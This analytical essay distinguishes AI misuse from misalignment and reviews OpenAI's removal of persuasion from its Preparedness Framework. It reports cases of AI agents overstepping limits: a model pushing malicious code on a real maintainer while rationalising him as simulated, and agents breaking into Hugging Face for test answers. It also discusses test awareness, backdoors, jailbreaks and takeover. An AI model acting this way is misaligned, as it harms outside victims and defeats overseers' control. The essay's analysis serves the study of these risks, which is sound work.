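During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were, its behaviour would be closer to a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. In long tasks, a model often works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code, added between zero and 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected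 with the test, and let it continue. They ran 25 trials for each number of statements tested.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial the researchers observed, even with all 16 statements of added evidence in place. But its answers to direct questions changed after about four statements, when it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Most of the other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for several the gap largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

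The researchers then added an explicit order not to attack to the 16 statements. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find this concerning, although they point out that such orders would usually appear in the instructions, not in a summary. Mythos 5 did not attack in the other 22 trials, which suggests that the instruction AISI left out would probably have prevented much of what happened, so omitting it was a real failing by AISI.

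Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It argued that the maintainer must be a planted bot because they used AI coding tools, although many human programmers do too. In some answers it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the model's training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they do not have enough information about the training to confirm this.

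All this is fairly strong evidence that Mythos 5 was not simply misinformed, but it does not show what the model "knew" when it attacked. The model could answer a direct question correctly without having taken the same consideration into account during the task. The researchers relied on the model's answers and written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The replays were also simulations, so if the model suspected it was in a simulation, it was right. Järviniemi and colleagues think their main findings hold despite this.

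Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for the other four, which included all the Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5. The researchers can't say whether these newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test, because the models suspected that somebody was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of trials. Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of trials it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

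### Which facts decide the label

The table puts the four questions about intention, execution, rules and harm to each case.

| Case | Who intended harm | Who carried it out | Whose rules it broke | Does the harm count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The operators | Claude for the most part, with people approving the main steps | Anthropic's, and presumably the target countries' laws | Yes |
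| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No person; the agents wanted test answers | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's | Yes |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Depends on what the user asked for | OpenAI's agent | The Australian government's | Yes, though OpenAI says the data were not personal |
| AISI test, July 2026 | No person; the agent wanted to finish the task | Mythos 5 | Those of GitHub, the site that hosts the project; AISI's intentions, but no written instruction | Attempted harm; none known to have resulted |

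An AI agent did most or all of the work in every case, so the second question hardly distinguishes the cases. The first question separates the espionage campaign from the two tests, and its answer depends on what the agents were told to do. The spies, OpenAI and AISI all told their agents to hack something, but the spies named real organisations as targets, while OpenAI and AISI meant the hacking to stay inside the test. If a manager at OpenAI had told the agents to fetch the answers from Hugging Face, most people would call it misuse, though Shah and colleagues' definition would not cover it if the company had approved the order.

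When nobody ordered the harm, whether it counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on the model's grounds for its beliefs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Its first steps look like mistakes, because the people running the test had given it the false belief. Later steps would be misalignment if the model had plenty of evidence that the targets were real and explained it away.

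Mythos 5 had no such excuse in AISI's test. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. But even if the model sincerely believed that the maintainer was simulated, Shah and colleagues would still call this misalignment if training had taught the model to reach convenient conclusions, as they do with the trading system in their example. AISI (2026) also calls it misalignment, for a simpler reason. It defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", and nobody intended the model to act this way.

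The operators did not want the harm, so these cases are misalignment rather than misuse, even if the operators should have foreseen it. Whether they should have foreseen it determines whether they were also negligent. OpenAI had the clearer warning, because its own staff had seen agents reaching the internet in late May. AISI had a public warning on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that models under test had broken into another company. AISI's agents acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July. Four days is a short time to redesign a test, but pausing one takes less time. AISI says that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

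Experts differ on how harshly to judge this. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping the 2026 incidents together, because OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's tests had internet access by accident, and AISI allowed internet access on purpose. Martin thinks they all lacked monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety laboratory Apollo Research, calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in the same article, but agrees that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

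### Who is answerable, and what the remedy is

After the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned the operators' accounts, informed the victims and the authorities, and improved its software for detecting attacks. These remedies for misuse make sense because there was somebody to exclude. They are limited here because a banned group can switch to another company's model, and a court is unlikely to reach people who work for a foreign government.

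OpenAI had no accounts to ban after the Hugging Face breach. It shut down the research model that had done most of the damage and paused some of its training of other models. It is now changing its rewards to teach agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and training them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to the kind of test that went wrong. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Training and monitoring are the two lines of defence that Shah and colleagues prescribe for misalignment.

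OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so all of this fell to one company. In AISI's case, the responsibilities are split between Anthropic, which alone can retrain Mythos 5, and AISI, which can change the test. AISI has promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while a test is running, and checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. AISI would have had less reason to make these changes if it had called the incident pure misalignment, and Anthropic would have had less reason to examine its model if it had called the incident a badly designed test.

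Hacking laws are hard to apply when nobody meant any harm, because they generally require that a person intended to gain access or knew that it was unauthorised. An AI model also cannot go to prison or pay damages. The Record reported that the incidents have raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply. Civil negligence claims seem to fit better than criminal charges, because they depend on what a reasonable developer or tester would have done and do not require that anybody wanted the harm. A victim would then need evidence of what the company knew and when, and the company holds most of that evidence.

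Victims have to respond before they know whether an intrusion is misuse or misalignment. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose model it was, and the open-source maintainer refused the malicious code without knowing that an AI had written it. The same precautions work whether spies direct an agent or it acts on its own. OpenAI expects more of both kinds of intrusion, warning that other people may soon use comparable models to attack on purpose.

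## Proposals to drop or redraw the line between misuse and misalignment

Some researchers think most work on AI risk could ignore whether a human or an AI system is behind the harm, as Hugging Face had to when it stopped its intruder. Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a short talk based on his research at OpenAI. He meant the talk as a provocation. The other speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are, but they all listed misuse and misalignment.

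### Ngo's argument

Ngo argues that the line between misuse and misalignment blurs as AI systems change from tools to agents. Someone who does harm with a tool has to keep using it, whereas someone who misuses an agent gives it a goal and leaves it to act alone. From then on, the agent behaves much like one that chose the same goal itself. The two cases differ only in how they began, and Ngo doubts that this is the best way to divide threats. The spies who used Claude in 2025 also approved the main steps of the attack after starting it, but people will probably supervise agents less as the technology improves.

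Ngo thinks that getting a model to do what its developer wants is largely the same job as keeping criminals away from it, and gives pairs of matching problems. This would counter the objection that engineers still need the distinction between misuse and misalignment because the two jobs are different.

| Misalignment | Misuse | What the problems share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring what an AI system does | Monitoring what users do with it | Much of the monitoring software |
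| Detecting a model that behaves well for a while and then changes course | Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted in the model | Certain inputs make the model behave completely differently |
| AI systems passing hidden messages to each other | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules | An input leads a model to do something bad |

Some experimental evidence supports this overlap. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small add-ons for AI models on advice and stories that illustrate the values Anthropic has set out for Claude. The training material contained no jailbreaks, but the add-ons made the models harder to jailbreak and less likely to leak embarrassing information in simulated offices. The add-ons also made the models refuse more harmless requests, and the experiments used small models.

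Ngo thinks that, for governance, the size of the actor matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. His main example is biological weapons. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst ones, though people usually worry about terrorists building them with a model whose weights anyone can download. The worry about terrorists is a reason to keep weights private. Someone who worries about states might want more open models, because a state that wants these weapons will have powerful AI whether or not companies publish theirs, and published models help with defence.

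The scale of deployment matters for misalignment too. A misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a company has deployed to a million people or that a major military uses widely.

This is a good argument for paying attention to the actor's size, but a weaker one for dropping the distinction. Terrorists and states are both misusers, so the example shows that "misuse" is too broad a category for deciding whether to publish a model. Dividing misuse by the size of the actor would solve that problem, and misalignment could remain separate.

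### The misaligned coalition

Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways". Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. Either the humans or the AI systems may be in charge, and it may be unclear which. Ngo thinks people who work on technical defences or governance usually don't need to know.

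The idea of a misaligned coalition covers some cases that Google DeepMind's definitions do not. For example, if the head of an AI laboratory trains a secret loyalty into a model in order to take power illegitimately, the two form a misaligned coalition, regardless of who counts as the developer.

The word "illegitimate" is a problem because people will disagree about which power grabs it covers, just as they disagree about what counts as harm. A minister who uses AI to list likely opponents, for example, may have a law that permits it. The idea of a misaligned coalition also leaves out many cases of misuse and misalignment. A poisoner or a fraudster usually isn't after power, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get test answers. The idea covers some of the most dangerous cases of both, but it cannot replace the two categories.

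Ngo also has a political reason for his proposal. People who fear small actors want central control over AI, while people who fear large actors want that control spread out, and he suspects that the first view appeals more to Democrats and the second to Republicans. In another talk, *Third wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, he describes the first fear as one of anarchy and the second as one of concentrated power. Either fear can be about humans or AI systems. He takes the US Constitution as a model for reconciling the two fears, because its checks and balances are meant to prevent both dangers.

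### Harm that people knowingly accept

In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objects to the categories because a single disaster may happen only if both a human and an AI system go wrong. She imagines a businessman, Bob, who can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. Such systems slowly accumulate resources, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed on paper. Bob suspects that if people keep buying them, they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as firms whose managers expect climate change to be a catastrophe still buy petrol vehicles.

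Grace defines misuse as bad outcomes that the people involved wanted, and misalignment as bad outcomes that the AI wanted and its creators did not. In her story, the AI systems wanted the worthless future, but it came about only because people like Bob knowingly chose it. She concludes that this outcome requires both a misuser and a misaligned AI. It may also be an accident on the part of the legislators or manufacturers who left the decision to Bob.

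Calling Bob a misuser stretches the word, because he wants to run his business and merely accepts the harm. Grace is right that the categories overlap, but they can still be useful. If the disaster requires both the buyers' choices and the systems' aims, it could be prevented by legislators changing the choices or by engineers changing the aims.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, is more concerned with developers than with customers. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he says he expects "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment" of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) To Krueger, "accident" implies that nobody could have predicted the harm, which absolves the people who should have known better. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants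 that, he argues, but people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He therefore thinks that harm from known negligence is neither accident nor misuse.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's plan, replied that calling something an accident often does imply blame. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. Shah thought that "structural", the term Krueger favours, suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people would then think developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

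Both of them seem to be right about how some people hear the word "accident", and the dispute is partly about wording. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes a more substantial point in a comment. He wants to keep the distinction between AI that does what its designers intended and AI that does what they never wanted, because newcomers who hear about AI killing everyone tend to assume that somebody ordered it. But he agrees with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, if two countries each told their AI systems to win a war and the systems wiped out humanity in the crossfire, Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse.

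Another way to deal with negligence is to count it as misuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* includes "reckless deployment without adequate safeguards" as well as intentional harm. This keeps the focus on human decisions but puts a careless testing team in the same category as a spy. A separate category for negligence seems better, since the testers need stricter procedures and the spy needs to be kept out.

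### Why obedient AI can be dangerous

The strongest reason to keep the distinction is that reducing one danger may increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many alignment techniques make an AI system more useful to whoever controls it, including people who want to do harm. They discuss future systems that are much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work, and call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

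If such a system is misaligned, it may try to take power from humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this argument is credible but not established. One objection is that moderate power might serve most goals as well as extreme power, but they reply that extreme power would still help with open-ended goals. Another is that the system might run on habits it learned in training and never pursue a single overall goal, but they reply that a system this capable would probably be able to plan.

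An aligned AI system will help the people who control it do what they want, which may include ruling everyone else. Friederich's *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* argues that such AI would give its operators so much power that someone would almost certainly exploit it eventually, with catastrophic results. Misuse on this scale seems to require alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that keeps departing from their instructions. Spies who used Claude in 2025 had a minor version of this problem when it invented findings.

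Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off follows from the definition of alignment. An AI system could be aligned with everyone whose interests matter. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to help somebody else do so. A system whose goals change with its controllers' goals is better suited to an elaborate plot than one whose goals merely match theirs today, but the second kind may become misaligned when the controllers' goals change.

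Whether there is a trade-off in practice therefore depends on developers' techniques. In one common technique, people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In another, researchers alter a model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest. Both techniques work just as well for making a model harmful or dishonest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from an AI system that follows written principles, admitted that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

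### Misuse by users and by designers

A user who wants to do harm usually has to get around a finished model's safeguards. Companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training works against misuse, but training for helpfulness and honesty makes the model's answers more valuable to anyone who gets past the safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without enough helpfulness and honesty training would be much less dangerous, even with no harmlessness training.

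A model's designers can retrain it to suit their own purposes, so they don't need to get around its safeguards. A government or the company's owners may also force them to retrain it. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, is in much the same position as a designer.

In *Position*, a paper on how alignment research can help censors, Ball and Hackemann (2026) document how designers already use alignment techniques for political purposes. China's internet regulator reportedly requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer, and about half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The same method stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They acknowledge that a government can censor AI without alignment techniques, for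 example by banning foreign models, and that courts in democracies offer some protection.

Distinguishing users from designers helps reconcile Ngo's argument with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's. When the misuser is a customer, the developer can often train the model against both misuse and misalignment at once, as Lowet and Kurzeja did. But the developer chooses which values to train in. When Lowet and Kurzeja trained their add-ons on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values, the models became easier to jailbreak. A designer who wanted a model to serve one political leader could presumably use similar methods.

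Preventing misuse can conflict with preventing misalignment, most clearly over corrigibility. A corrigible system lets people correct its goals, which is valuable if the goals turn out to be wrong, but it will also accept new goals from a dictator who takes over the company that controls it. A system that resisted such changes would be harder to misuse, but it would also be harder to correct if its goals were wrong.

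### Approaches that may avoid the trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend more research on robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. Robustness makes jailbreaks harder without giving anyone a new way to choose the model's goals. It could still backfire if those goals were bad, because a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect. They also favour AI control, which treats the model as an untrusted insider, as Google DeepMind plans to do.

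They call their broader programme "worst-case AI safety". Researchers would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving people fine-grained control over what a system does. They also want developers to test what a model's designers, or anyone who steals it, could do with it, not only how ordinary users could misuse it.

Social measures look more promising, because few of them reduce misuse by increasing misalignment, or the reverse. Less competition between companies or countries would give everyone more time to be careful. Outside risk assessments before release, checks on customers' identities and clearer liability should also reduce one or both dangers. Publishing model weights is an exception. It gives more people the chance to misuse a model and makes it harder to ensure that they deploy it safely, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps control of powerful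 AI from being limited to a few.

The argument has limits, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mostly acknowledge. They examine only a few techniques, and their conclusions concern systems that do not exist yet. They also think alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases the risk of misuse. That depends on how much it increases that risk and how much it reduces the risk of misalignment, and nobody has measured either effect.

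### Which decisions need the distinction

Courts need to know what each person intended and could have foreseen, and the labels "misuse" and "misalignment" are a poor substitute for that. California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its model was misaligned. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

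Companies can also use the word "misuse" in their own defence. The family of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. OpenAI replied that he had "misused" ChatGPT and had ignored its suggestions to seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit*. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). In this dispute, misuse means breaking the company's terms rather than deliberately using AI to cause harm.

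Some lawsuits allege failures by both the user and the model. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes one in which a woman says that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. If this is true, he misused the model, and the model was arguably also misaligned. A court can weigh his fault and OpenAI's without classifying the case as either misuse or misalignment.

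A bad outcome does not prove misalignment. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that almost any harm can look "unintended" afterwards if nobody settled beforehand what the system was supposed to do. Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known at the time.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment is more useful for choosing defences, which is why Google DeepMind's researchers sort risks by who has bad intent. But their main remedy for misalignment, better training feedback, does little to stop a company head who wants the system to do harm, and may give that person a more reliable tool. So a developer has to ask whether the danger comes from users, from the model or from its own leaders.

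The distinction matters most for research priorities. *Alignment is not all you need*, an online essay, suggests that existing measures, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, can deal with most misuse, whereas nobody is really sure how to solve misalignment. People who accept this will put more research money into misalignment. People who fear different dangers may also disagree about how fast to build AI. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* argues that a laboratory that trusts itself and mainly fears misuse has a reason to race to build a powerful defensive system. For someone who mainly fears accidents and thinks alignment is hard, racing is among the worst options. A single category for both dangers would hide these disagreements.

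Ngo's proposal works best for preventing seizures of power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists concentration of power among a few humans separately from catastrophic misuse and misalignment, but says the three can overlap. Many of the precautions are the same whether a general or an AI system leads the seizure, such as requiring several people to approve important actions and letting outsiders inspect powerful models. An inspector who finds that a model secretly favours one politician has good reason to block its release before finding out whether somebody trained it to do so or the bias arose by chance.

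## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework

Inspecting a model before release only helps with dangers that someone has decided to look for. AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities to test for and what protections those capabilities require. OpenAI's first framework included political persuasion, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI gave reasons for the removal, which can be distinguished from the motives that critics suspect.

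### The 2023 framework

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. It rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and it would stop developing a model if any rating was still critical.

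OpenAI rated models on persuasion by the kind of human persuasion they could match. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of work, such as when a campaigner talks to voters one at a time. OpenAI worried that a model could produce any persuasion up to its own level at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can match or do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
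| Medium | Typical human writing or conversation, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

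OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and "country-wide change agent" is too vague to test. But OpenAI mentioned neither deaths nor financial losses in its reasons for the upper two levels, which suggests that it saw damage to democracy as serious in itself at the time.

### What version 2 changed

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps only the high and critical capability levels. OpenAI can now release a model with a high capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it plans separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models.

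OpenAI also created a second list, of "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list, which also includes deliberately underperforming in tests, but left persuasion off both lists.

The new version counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with many lesser harms by other means. To qualify for tracking, a risk must meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework by Meta:

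- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario reaches the threshold for severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could produce the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or for the same cost.
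- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI gave three reasons for dropping persuasion. First, it said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without specifying which criteria they fail. Second, it said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Its own contributions include helping to run C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and supporting state bills on the same subject. Third, it said that it was handling persuasion through other measures. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists these other measures as the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

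OpenAI kept part of the old category under other names. In 2023, the category also covered deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over information or access. Version 2 lists deception in a research category about models that undermine their own safeguards, and social engineering in one about models that carry out long tasks without human direction. So OpenAI still studies models that manipulate people on their own initiative, which is mostly a misalignment problem, but it dropped the case where a person uses a model to manipulate voters, which is misuse.

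### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies, published in Science and Nature in December 2025, came too late to influence OpenAI's decision but help to test it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Several of the researchers worked at AISI. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

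The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with the control group. Talking to a model changed people's minds 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, whereas two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. Tailoring the argument to the individual, the danger people often associate with political AI, added less than half a point. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to people's morals. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

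In the Nature study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The American election experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a model that supported her. The effects across the experiments were well above those usually found for political advertising, and about a third remained more than a month later.

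Vargiu and Nai (2025) observe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots were equally persuasive whether they were right or wrong.

Neither study shows that a chatbot changed an election result, or even how many votes one would change. Lin and colleagues recorded people's stated preferences and voting intentions, which may differ from how they vote. A strong Trump supporter who moves four points towards Harris still supports Trump. The participants had also agreed to take part, while a campaign would have to persuade busy people to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents would have chatbots too. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be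 the same in a real campaign. They could be larger if people did not know.

A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. Suppose, hypothetically, that a campaign gets one voter in 20 to talk to its chatbot, and one in 25 of those switches sides. Then 0.2 percent of all voters would have switched, changing the gap between the candidates by 0.4 percentage points, which is enough to decide only a very close election.

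*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with human advocates. Some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for immigration, while others argued with one of four chatbots about immigration or the minimum wage. The paper reports an average effect of 0.203 scale points for the chatbots and 0.135 for the human advocates, so the chatbots' effect was about 50% larger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the chatbots could answer objections. But it resembles the choice a campaign faces, since campaigns can't send a skilled advocate to every voter.

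These results would probably put the chatbots at medium or somewhat above on OpenAI's 2023 scale. None of the chatbots came close to being able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

### Applying the five criteria to an election

If a foreign government ran chatbots that talked to millions of voters before a close national election, and its preferred candidate won because of them, would this meet OpenAI's criteria?

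The scenario is a **plausible** way to change the election result. For severe harm to follow, the new government would also have to do something disastrous that the losing candidate would not have done, such as starting a war. But OpenAI already tracks AI self-improvement, where the path to harm is also indirect, because rapid progress could have severe consequences that it calls "hard-to-predict". If that is plausible enough, it is difficult to reject the election scenario just because the harm comes later and through other people's decisions.

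Persuasion is partly measurable. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect differences of less than a point between methods, but they needed tens of thousands of people, and OpenAI wants automated tests that keep up with frequent releases. The result of a conversation is also of little use for estimating how many voters a campaign can reach. Tests for biological weapons have a similar gap, since OpenAI cannot infer from a model's skill at laboratory troubleshooting how many terrorists will try to build a weapon. Difficulty of measurement cannot explain why persuasion is on neither list, because OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category even though it says it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting.

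Whether the outcome is **severe** depends mostly on how harm is measured. If the votes are counted peacefully and the loser accepts the result, nobody has died and there may be no economic damage. The outcome would then not be severe by OpenAI's definition, however many people the foreign government deceived. Later economic damage could reach the threshold. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a policy that cut output by one percent would cost about $300 billion. But OpenAI would have to show that the policy resulted from the chatbots and that the other candidate would have done better.

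It is reasonable to give persuasion a lower priority than biological weapons, because a company needs a threshold it can measure and one manipulated election in a healthy democracy is less bad than a pandemic. But a definition that counts only casualties and money would also exclude a bloodless seizure of power that permanently ended elections.

The outcome is **net new** in some respects. Politicians have always tried to persuade voters, and *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. Under OpenAI's criterion, however, scale, cost and who is acting also matter. Holding nine-minute conversations with ten million voters would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 people working full time for a year. In 2021, a rich presidential campaign could have paid for that,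 but a small extremist group could not have, and a foreign government would have had trouble hiding it.

However, persuasion may not require a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and used a second model, trained to predict persuasiveness, to choose among its replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to about nine, matching or exceeding an older version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model still relied on a more capable one. Even so, the result gives some support to OpenAI's view that society needs to respond, since testing OpenAI's models will not stop someone who uses another company's.

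Persuasion usually fails the **instantaneous or irremediable** criterion because of the nature of its harm. Much of the persuasive effect fades within weeks, courts can investigate illegal campaigning, and voters can remove a bad government at the next election. But the election result stands even if opinions change back, so the winner may have years in office. If the winner uses those years to capture the courts and the electoral commission, voters may have no feasible remedy left. Whether the harm can be remedied therefore depends on how strong a country's institutions are, which OpenAI cannot find out by testing a model.

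### Critics and defenders

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune the day after the change. Courtney Radsch, who holds fellowships at Brookings and two other policy institutes, called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris". She said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

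Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia to fight AI-manipulated content, thought that downgrading deception was a mistake as models become more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues", but offered no evidence for this in the article. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more careful, saying it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing them.

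Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral. Krishna thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or include it in its existing rules, and said it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

An AI safety researcher at another organisation gave the clearest defence of the removal, speaking anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service. He said persuasion is difficult to test before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than helping somebody make a weapon or attack a computer network.

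He is right that persuasion can do good or harm. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A model that argues well is not dangerous in the same way as one that can design a pathogen, and a company that tried to make its models unpersuasive would probably make them worse at explaining things. But OpenAI tracks hacking skills, even though they help defenders as well as attackers.

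OpenAI's point about society also has limits. Labels that show where content came from may help people recognise a fake video, but they are unlikely to do much about persuasion by a chatbot that is openly an AI. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their views.

### Will the harm stay reversible?

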